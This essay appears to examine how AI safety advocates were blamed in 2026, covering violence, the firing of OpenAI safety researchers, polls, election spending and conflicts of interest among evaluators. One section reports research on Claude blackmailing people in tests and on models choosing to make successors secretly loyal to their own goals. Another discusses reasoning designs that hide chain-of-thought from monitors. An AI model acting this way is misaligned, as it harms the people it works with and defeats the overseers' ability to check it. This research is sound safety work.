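People can also blame warnings for what someone does after hearing them. OpenAI's policy chief connected the April 2026 attack on Altman's home with irresponsible criticism of AI. The argument has some force, because a person who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone can see violence against them as self-defence. Advocates should expect a few listeners to draw that conclusion. Critics often cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, in which he wrote that countries enforcing a ban on advanced AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He was describing how governments might enforce a treaty, but an angry reader could miss the distinction between that and private violence.

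Responsibility should depend on what the speaker did. Someone who calls for an attack, or who knowingly exaggerates a danger, bears part of the blame if an attack follows. Someone who honestly reports a danger and rejects violence bears little of it, just as a doctor who exposes a harmful drug is not responsible for an assault on its manufacturer. A rule that held every speaker responsible for later violence would also apply to politicians who call AI researchers traitors.

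An attack also shouldn't change an observer's beliefs about whether AI is dangerous, because a frightened person could commit one whether or not the fear was justified. It could still do advocates great political damage, because the public would focus on the victim and the suspect instead of the advocates' argument.

### Whether writing about dangerous AI makes AI dangerous

A stranger accusation is that the warnings teach AI to misbehave. Language models learn from text that includes stories and essays about AI deceiving people, and a model trained on many of these might learn that this is how an AI behaves.

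In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that the "original source" of Claude's blackmail was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. *'Maybe me too'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Elon Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?", referring to Yudkowsky, and added, "Maybe me too." Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of blaming the internet for its own product. Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) was more sympathetic to the theory and concluded that a positive view of the world had never been more valuable to society. Its author said he had met mainly hostility when he raised the possibility earlier.

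Anthropic's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more careful than its post. It attributes the blackmail mainly to gaps in the company's own safety training. Nearly all of that training had used ordinary chats, so Claude had not learned how to behave when it could act on its own, for example by sending emails. In an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, "most likely" from science fiction. The researchers then trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories in which AI behaves well, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

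In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the theory more directly by training small language models from scratch on different sets of text. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, including fiction about evil machines, and replaced them with other text. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

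Each model then answered thousands of questions that offered a choice between two actions. In one, the model could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers had written documents to match some of the questions but not others, to see whether the effect would spread to the unmatched ones. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

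| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI in the models' training data clearly affected their answers. But the filter removed novels, news and technical papers together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from safety researchers' writing. Adding more bad examples had a modest effect, and only on the matching questions. After further training of the kind companies use to make models helpful and safe, the model trained on extra bad examples chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did. But extra bad examples had a lasting effect when the researchers added them late in the original training.

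The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and they only had to choose between two written answers, which is much easier than carrying out a plot. The most useful result may be that adding examples of good behavior helped far more than leaving out text about dangerous AI. Many of those examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so a developer would gain more by adding such text than by persuading people to stop writing about the danger.

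If a model trained on warnings about AI caused real harm, the people who wrote the warnings would have helped cause it, but their share of the blame would be small. The developer chooses the text a model is first trained on, trains it further and decides when to release it, and Kutasov and colleagues showed that the developer can correct much of the problem. Blaming Yudkowsky for Claude's blackmail would be scapegoating if anyone meant it more seriously than Musk seems to have.

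### Health officials and earthquake experts

In 2020, American health officials warned of a danger that soon proved real, but many people turned on them anyway. *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (Ward et al., 2022) covers March 2020 to January 2021. It documents 1,499 reports of harassment and the departures of 222 officials, 36% of them in places with reports of harassment. Of the local health departments that answered a national survey, 57% had experienced harassment. Some of the officials would have left even without it, because the work was exhausting and many were near retirement.

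Other surveys had similar results. In the spring of 2021, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention surveyed about 26,000 public health workers, and 23% said they had felt bullied, threatened or harassed because of their work. *US Adults' Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Topazian et al., 2022) found that the share of adults who thought threatening officials over business closures was justified rose from 15% in November 2020 to 21% in the summer of 2021.

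People blamed the officials less for the virus than for the harm done by fighting it. They could see closed schools and businesses and trace them to an official's order, but they couldn't identify the people whom the closures had saved. AI safety advocates have not had the power to close anything. If governments did pause AI development on their advice and the stock market fell, advocates would be in much the same position, because nobody could see a catastrophe that the pause had prevented.

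In Italy, experts got into trouble for the opposite reason, which was reassuring the public. In March 2009, after months of small tremors, government advisers on earthquakes met in the city of L'Aquila. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors were favourable because they released energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people. Families there traditionally went outside after a tremor, but relatives said that some victims had stayed indoors because of the reassurance.

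In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge faulted them for a superficial assessment that misled the public, though headlines abroad said that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeals court acquitted the six in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions. The first court had blamed a whole panel of experts for one official's statement.

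One man, a laboratory technician named Giampaolo Giuliani, had warned of an earthquake. He said he could predict earthquakes from radon gas, and about a week before the disaster the authorities reported him for causing alarm. Many people later treated him as a prophet, although seismologists reject his method and he had expected an earthquake in a different town. An accident can therefore vindicate someone whose reasoning was poor. It can also ruin people who offered reassurance, which for AI would mean executives and officials who called the danger a hoax or said their safeguards were sufficient.

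### When each outcome is more likely

Vindication is more likely if the accident is sudden and resembles something advocates described beforehand, if investigators without a stake in the outcome trace it to a developer's decision, and if advocates have a bill ready that costs the public little. The break-in at Hugging Face met most of these conditions. It also happened at OpenAI, which many safety advocates had criticised for years, and it barely affected ordinary people.

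People are more likely to blame those who warned if the harm grows gradually, if it results from a test safety researchers ran, or if the remedy hurts more people than the accident did. An accident at Anthropic would be especially dangerous for the safety community because many of the best-known warnings, and much of the money behind them, come from people connected with the company. Independent researchers who had criticised Anthropic could point to their record, but the public would be looking for someone to punish.

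## How blame could cost safety work its influence

Blame can weaken AI safety work without changing what most people think about AI. Safety researchers' influence over AI policy depends on a small number of officials, donors, managers and engineers, and it shrinks if those people decide that the researchers are more trouble than they are worth. People usually make such decisions in private, and polls don't measure them.

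### Officials and public institutes

Officials take a political risk when they meet researchers from a movement that the White House has mocked. If officials avoid these meetings, researchers lose the chance to explain a test result or point out a flaw in a draft rule before it takes effect. The clearest sign of lost access came in February 2025, when the American delegation to the Paris summit included nobody from the government's AI Safety Institute. Later cases are harder to find because declined meetings leave no public record.

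A government can also narrow what a public institute does. Once officials associate "safety" with censorship, leaders who want to keep their institute open have a reason to drop any work that attracts the accusation. So far, the changes at the renamed American institute and its parent agency have hurt researchers who study bias and misinformation more than those who study loss of control.

### Donors, lawyers and recruits

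Donors who see their names in hostile articles may stop giving or give anonymously. The groups they fund then have to cut work or disclose less, and critics can object to the secrecy too. When FTX collapsed, the field lost one of its main funders because the money was gone, not because a donor feared blame.

The best evidence from 2026 that blame drives donors away comes from Leading the Future, the industry-backed political network on the other side of the debate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given the network $25 million and planned to give another $25 million. The network then helped defeat Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary. Brockman withdrew the second donation after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the network's only named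 Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not donate again.

*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, which is on the industry's side, has a nonprofit arm that can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors. It adds that the groups asking for tougher rules have a transparency problem too.

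Legal demands take staff time as well as money. If two of a nonprofit's ten employees spend six weeks collecting documents for a subpoena, it loses only about 2% of its working year, but if those are the last six weeks before a vote on its bill, it has a fifth fewer staff to work on the bill. Encode survived OpenAI's subpoenas, and the bill it had helped to draft became law, but the Stanford Internet Observatory lost most of its staff after years of lawsuits and congressional demands. By the autumn of 2026, official investigators were mostly pursuing the companies. California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, thezvi reports.

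Blame could also put off recruits. A graduate who hears that AI safety is a cult may choose another career without anyone in the field knowing. The available signs concern people already working in AI, and they suggest the opposite effect. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, said 1,386 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that the companies are the ones worried about recruitment, because they fear their employees will decide they are working for "the bad guys."

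### What happened at OpenAI after the failed dismissal of Altman

Managers who come to see safety staff as disloyal may fire them, and colleagues who keep their jobs may decide to say less. People inside and outside the company then hear fewer warnings.

OpenAI had a first round of such losses after its board failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures by May 2024 among people known for their concern about safety. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two of them for allegedly leaking information. It also closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people and had been promised 20% of the company's computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who left, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks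 of advanced AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over publication.

The timing suggests that safety staff lost influence partly because people associated them with the failed dismissal. But Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, said he left because safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and his team had struggled to get computing power. Commercial pressure could have caused both problems even if the board had never attempted the dismissal.

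### The three dismissals of 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

The dispute began with how AI models reason. Many models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read these steps for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In a 2025 paper, Korbak, Balesni and their coauthors asked companies to preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer and write down less.

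Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one in August. Balesni says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before he shared it. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

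On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, they named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies that he gave The Information anything confidential.

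In a 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described. It said the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out." According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also told National Public Radio that the three had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

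The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees. They wrote that they were not the source of the leak and had no motive for it, since the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Wang had been able to read an executive's email because she had once needed access for recruiting. She wrote that she had asked the company to remove her access, that it had failed to do so, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the access itself was not the problem.

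OpenAI was also tightening its security overall. Employees had complained for years that it was lax, and in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one source in The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. In mid-October federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A company correcting lax security may punish conduct it used to tolerate. Korbak and colleagues made a similar complaint, writing that "conduct that was considered normal last month" now seemed to be grounds for dismissal.

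OpenAI may have had a real security concern and still have treated the three unfairly. Until it explains what they did, outsiders can't tell whether the accusation is true or whether the three were scapegoated. In January the company had published a policy that protects employees who raise concerns about AI safety (OpenAI, 2026). The policy doesn't settle the dispute, because OpenAI says it acted on how the three handled information, not on the concerns they raised.

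The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but frightened employees are unlikely to say so in public. An engineer who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak losing his job can only be safe by avoiding all such conversations.

### The letter from Congress and the new evaluators

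On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the three "apparent whistleblowers" he had dismissed. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models on hold until there was independent oversight. They gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. The lawmakers acknowledged OpenAI's answer that it had enforced its rules on sensitive information.

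They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, staff noticed a relevant weakness before anyone outside the company was harmed, and OpenAI would lose such warnings if staff stayed silent.

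The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will study its models from inside. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi judges that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

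Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo has six people at the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee's private warning could still alert Apollo to a problem.

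### Allies who avoid association

Politicians who agree with safety researchers may still refuse their help if accepting it would give opponents an easy attack. The researchers then lose a sponsor for their bills even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

Leading the Future tried this against Bores in December 2025, claiming in one of its first television advertisements that he was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried." Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* calls the claim inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had supported effective altruist groups before his arrest. Leading the Future used these two facts to link Bores to a fraud he had nothing to do with.

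The attacks seemed to help Bores at first. He was far from the front of a crowded field when Leading the Future chose him as its first target, and Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the attention boosted his campaign. He lost in June even though Public First, a network that favours stricter AI rules and has money from Anthropic, had spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. These figures don't show whether the advertisement about Bankman-Fried lost him votes.

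Other politicians could still have taken his defeat as a warning. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But by November, some politicians who had benefited from the network's money were asking for safeguards. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, and he publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

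### Rejecting a proposal because of its source

Blame can also discredit an idea. If opponents persuade people that a bill comes from a sect or a self-interested company, those people may reject it without considering what it would do.

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles, including one on whether atomic submarines were feasible. They attributed each article either to a trusted source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, or to a distrusted one, such as the Soviet newspaper Pravda. A net 23% of readers moved towards the article's view when the source was trusted, compared with 7% when it was distrusted. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

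The psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues found a larger effect in the 1980s, when they asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% of respondents thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. The share was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The share was therefore 36 points lower with a hostile source than with a neutral one.

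Few sources are as unpopular as a Cold War enemy, and few Americans know enough about effective altruism to dislike it. The positions of their own party's leaders probably matter more to them. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested the influence of leaders' positions in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), with 4,531 Americans, 24 policy issues and 48 short arguments. Learning the position of Donald Trump or Joe Biden often moved supporters of his party more than an argument did. But arguments against the leader's position were about as persuasive to supporters who knew it as to those who didn't.

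If this applies to AI, Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax could make Republicans less worried while leaving them open to evidence. A hostile label would do the most damage when legislators vote quickly, before hearing much else about a bill.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September 2026, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But only 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause AI development, compared with 58% of Harris voters. Party leaders may have caused this gap, because Trump had rejected a slowdown and Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. But Democrats are also generally more willing than Republicans to regulate industry, so the poll can't show how much of the gap came from leaders.

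### What Americans told pollsters

Polls show little sign that blame turned the public against AI safety. The table includes results from before the alarm of September 2026, two of them reported by Weigel and by Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. The later results include Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Pollster and question | Result | Source |
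|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gallup: should government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes | Gold |
| November 2025 | Edelman: are you "confident" about AI? | 32% yes | Weigel |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico: how great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate | The Blaze |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico: pause AI development or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue | The Blaze |
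| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac: are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac: do you support independent safety standards for AI companies? | 86% support | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| November 2026 | NBC exit poll: will AI do society more harm or more good? | Two thirds said harm | NDTV Profit |

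The questions differ too much to show a trend. A person can be concerned about a threat and still think it unlikely, so Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show that fear had grown since Politico's 63%. Politico's figure also combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Support for safety rules was already so high in 2025 that it had little room to rise.

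Politico conducted the poll behind its 63% figure on 13–15 September, just as Trump was writing his "hoax" posts and before most of the administration's attacks on effective altruism had reached anyone. These dates don't support Forlini's use of the figure as a sign that anti-AI feeling grew after the attacks began.

The same poll gives a rough measure of how many people think the warnings are marketing. About half of respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% called the warnings a way to make products look more powerful or important, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*.

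Blue Rose Research, the pollster David Shor's firm, has repeatedly measured how important voters consider different issues. Even after rising sharply in September, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Thezvi reports that Shor also found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action on AI, even after his pollsters reminded people about competition with China. That competition is the administration's main argument against a slowdown, and it had therefore not persuaded most voters that government should do nothing.

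### Meetings in Congress and an accord at the White House

Access to Congress improved in the same weeks. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September he arranged to meet one representative in Washington, but about six members came and asked questions such as "How much time do we have?" According to thezvi, who quotes Soares's account from Intelligencer, the new interest came especially from Democrats. Casar had already read the book and taken its argument seriously.

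METR was one of the critics' main targets in September, yet its president testified at the Senate hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, and METR later won an agreement with OpenAI. Kokotajlo and Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, also testified. An observer sympathetic to AI safety was surprised by how much the senators already knew, and wrote that one of them asked whether Congress should outlaw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

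The White House was openly hostile to the movement but adopted part of what its supporters wanted. On 29 September, five days after Axios reported on the memo against effective altruism, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

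Dario Amodei had asked for outside evaluators 17 days earlier, so the administration accepted a weaker version of an idea from the man its allies were attacking. It may have done so because the other companies also signed, or because a voluntary promise requires little. The accord has no legal force, and safety campaigners and some Democrats criticised Trump for dismissing this, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI nonetheless presented its November agreements with the four evaluators as a way to keep its commitments under the accord.

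### The midterm elections

The elections of 3 November tested whether supporting AI safety would hurt politicians at the polls. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results.

The higher success rate is weak evidence of voters' views, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. The two networks also spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then mostly stopped. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS summarises.

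Individual races are more informative. The figures below come from NDTV Profit, UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026).

| Candidate | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (Democrat), New York House primary | $15 million for him from Public First; $8 million against him from Leading the Future | Lost |
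| Scott Wiener (Democrat), California House seat | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Valerie Foushee (Democrat), North Carolina House primary | More than $1.6 million for her from Public First | Won |
| Darline Graham (Republican), South Carolina Senate seat | $4.8 million for her from Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied group | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (Republican), Montana House seat | More than $500,000 for him from Leading the Future; Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI companies, spent against him | Lost |
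| Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), Florida House seat | More than $300,000 for him from Leading the Future | Won |

Every Republican in the table lost and every Democrat except Bores won, as one would expect in a year when Democrats did well everywhere, so the effect of AI money is hard to see. Voters also had several reasons to be angry with the industry. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, but the wording doesn't separate fear of extinction from dislike of data centres that might raise electricity bills.

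Still, the election results make it hard to argue that blame had turned voters against AI safety. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress.

### Influence without legislation

Public concern and access to lawmakers had not produced a federal AI safety law by late November. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who calls the danger a hoax. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed to the 60-vote requirement after the election. Opponents of regulation can therefore block a bill without winning over the public if they give enough senators, or the president, a reason to refuse. "This comes from a doomsday cult" may be reason enough for a politician who already wants to say no.

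The lack of a law has other explanations besides blame. Congress had done little about AI before 2026, and two months is a short time to pass anything complicated. Some of the resistance comes from companies that support AI safety in public. Wiblin reports that Anthropic had quietly circulated a draft federal bill under which an order to stop training a dangerous model would expire after 45 days. The draft would also bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or accept independent evaluation, which would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York.

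### How to measure the effect of blame

The break-in at Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the administration's attacks reached the public within about ten weeks. A rise in concern over that period could mean that blame had no effect, or that concern would have risen more without it.

One way to separate the effect of the campaign from that of the accident and the warnings is to compare countries. People in Britain heard about the same accident and the same warnings, but their government did not campaign against effective altruism. When Politico asked about a pause in six countries, support ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. American support was 48%, in the middle of that range, so Americans were not unusually dismissive of the danger.

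A single poll can't show what changed, however. Nobody seems to have asked the same question in both countries beforehand, but suppose that support for a pause had been 40% in each in August. It would then have risen by 8 points in the United States and 11 in Britain, and the 3-point difference would be an estimate of how much the American campaign held down support. Even real August figures would give only a rough answer, because Britons also read Trump's posts, and Americans had an election and a fight over data centres at the same time.

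Researchers could get a more precise answer by randomly dividing congressional staff into four equal groups and showing them all the same AI bill. Two groups would also read that effective altruists had promoted the bill, while the other two would read nothing about its supporters. One group in each pair would also read an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Comparing the groups would show how much the effective altruist label reduces support, how much the break-in increases it, and whether the label still matters to people who know about the break-in.

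To test whether blame limits access, researchers could instead count how often the groups that critics attacked by name met with officials before and after mid-September 2026, and compare them with similar groups that the critics ignored. If the attacked groups gained fewer meetings than the others, blame probably limited their access even though the field as a whole was gaining it.

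## How safety advocates have answered the blame

The AI safety community has no leader, so nobody chose a common reply to the attacks of 2026. Anthropic's executives disowned effective altruism, while the movement's own organisations tried to explain it. Evaluators pointed to their rules on funding, and campaigners looked for Republican allies or attacked the critics' donors. Experiments on persuasion help in judging these replies, but the most relevant ones concern trials, conflicted advice and climate change rather than AI.

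### Disowning the label

Anthropic has practical reasons to keep its distance from effective altruism, since it needs the goodwill of officials and investors. But the effective altruist label was only part of its trouble with the White House. Curi and Caputo report that months before the September memo, some Anthropic staff asked whether Dario Amodei could meet Trump. Officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird." The president's allies also thought the company employed too many liberals and Democrats.

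Critics cited records to dispute the denials. At least 50 current and former employees, investors and executives of Anthropic have signed a pledge to give away a tenth of their income, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in madata.gr's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*. Giving What We Can still lists Amodei, who signed as a graduate student, at number 43. A promise to give to charity implies no view about AI, and people leave movements they once admired. But Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, described the company's newly rich employees as open effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight," or at least curious about the movement. Anyone who accepts these categories will take a denial as a sign that the person is hiding their ties to the movement.

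Psychologists have tested the opposite approach, admitting a weakness before an opponent reveals it. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle presented 257 students with a mock criminal trial. Damaging evidence about the defendant did less harm when the defence lawyer mentioned it first than when the prosecutor introduced it, apparently because mentioning it made the defence more credible. A mock civil trial with 148 students had a similar result. Dolnik, Case and Williams found in 2003 that the advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to jurors.

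Admitting a weakness works better when the speaker also answers it. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of persuasion experiments found that messages that raised an objection and answered it were slightly more persuasive than messages that ignored it (average correlation about 0.08), while messages that raised an objection without answering it were slightly less persuasive (about −0.05). Anthropic would do better to say which of its leaders had ties to the movement and explain why those ties don't change the evidence about AI. Newspapers have already published the names, so it can no longer be the first to disclose them.

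### Explaining the movement

The Centre for Effective Altruism responded with openness, and its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP in November that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that it could explain them better. He saw the scrutiny as an opportunity because people had become curious. He also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health and development had received much more money for years. Robinson cited attendance at an October conference in New York as a sign of recovery, but attendance is weak evidence of how the movement is seen by people who would never go.

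Openness also gives critics more to quote. A researcher who writes as DataRepublican collected more than 25 gigabytes of the movement's material to map its network. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican describes research in which Rethink Priorities compared the moral weight of people, chickens and shrimp. DataRepublican concedes that the group did not claim to have established absolute ratios of worth, but still concludes that effective altruists do not necessarily see themselves as "humanity's advocates." A more secretive movement would have given critics less material, but it would also have looked more like the conspiracy they describe.

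### What evaluators disclose

The work of organisations that test or study AI systems is useful only if outsiders trust it. Three of these organisations handle money from AI companies in different ways.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Takes none, but uses free access to their models | Names major donors; refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers; promises to disclose conflicts it can't remove |
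| Apollo Research | Generally charges clients a market rate | Fees never depend on results; staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it |
| Epoch AI | Has had contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic | Lists donors of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts; weighs editorial independence when choosing partners |

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries. METR accepts no compensation for assessing risk. Apollo depends on clients and could lose one after a harsh report, while METR depends on donations, some of them recommended by Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once said that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers,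 but METR now refuses gifts from anyone who works at a frontier developer.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, and Epoch says it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Epoch announced FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI, in November 2024, but did not reveal until the following month that OpenAI had funded it. By then OpenAI had published an impressive score on the test, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open.

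Critics have used METR's disclosures as evidence against it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges praised METR's candour but argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. He also pointed out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, a weakness that disclosure cannot fix.

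The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, has a standard for independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found that the standard covers whether evaluators currently work for the company they are assessing, but not whether they recently left it or hope to join it. One person who worked on an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own disclosures. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months, and the Forum could easily adopt a similar rule.

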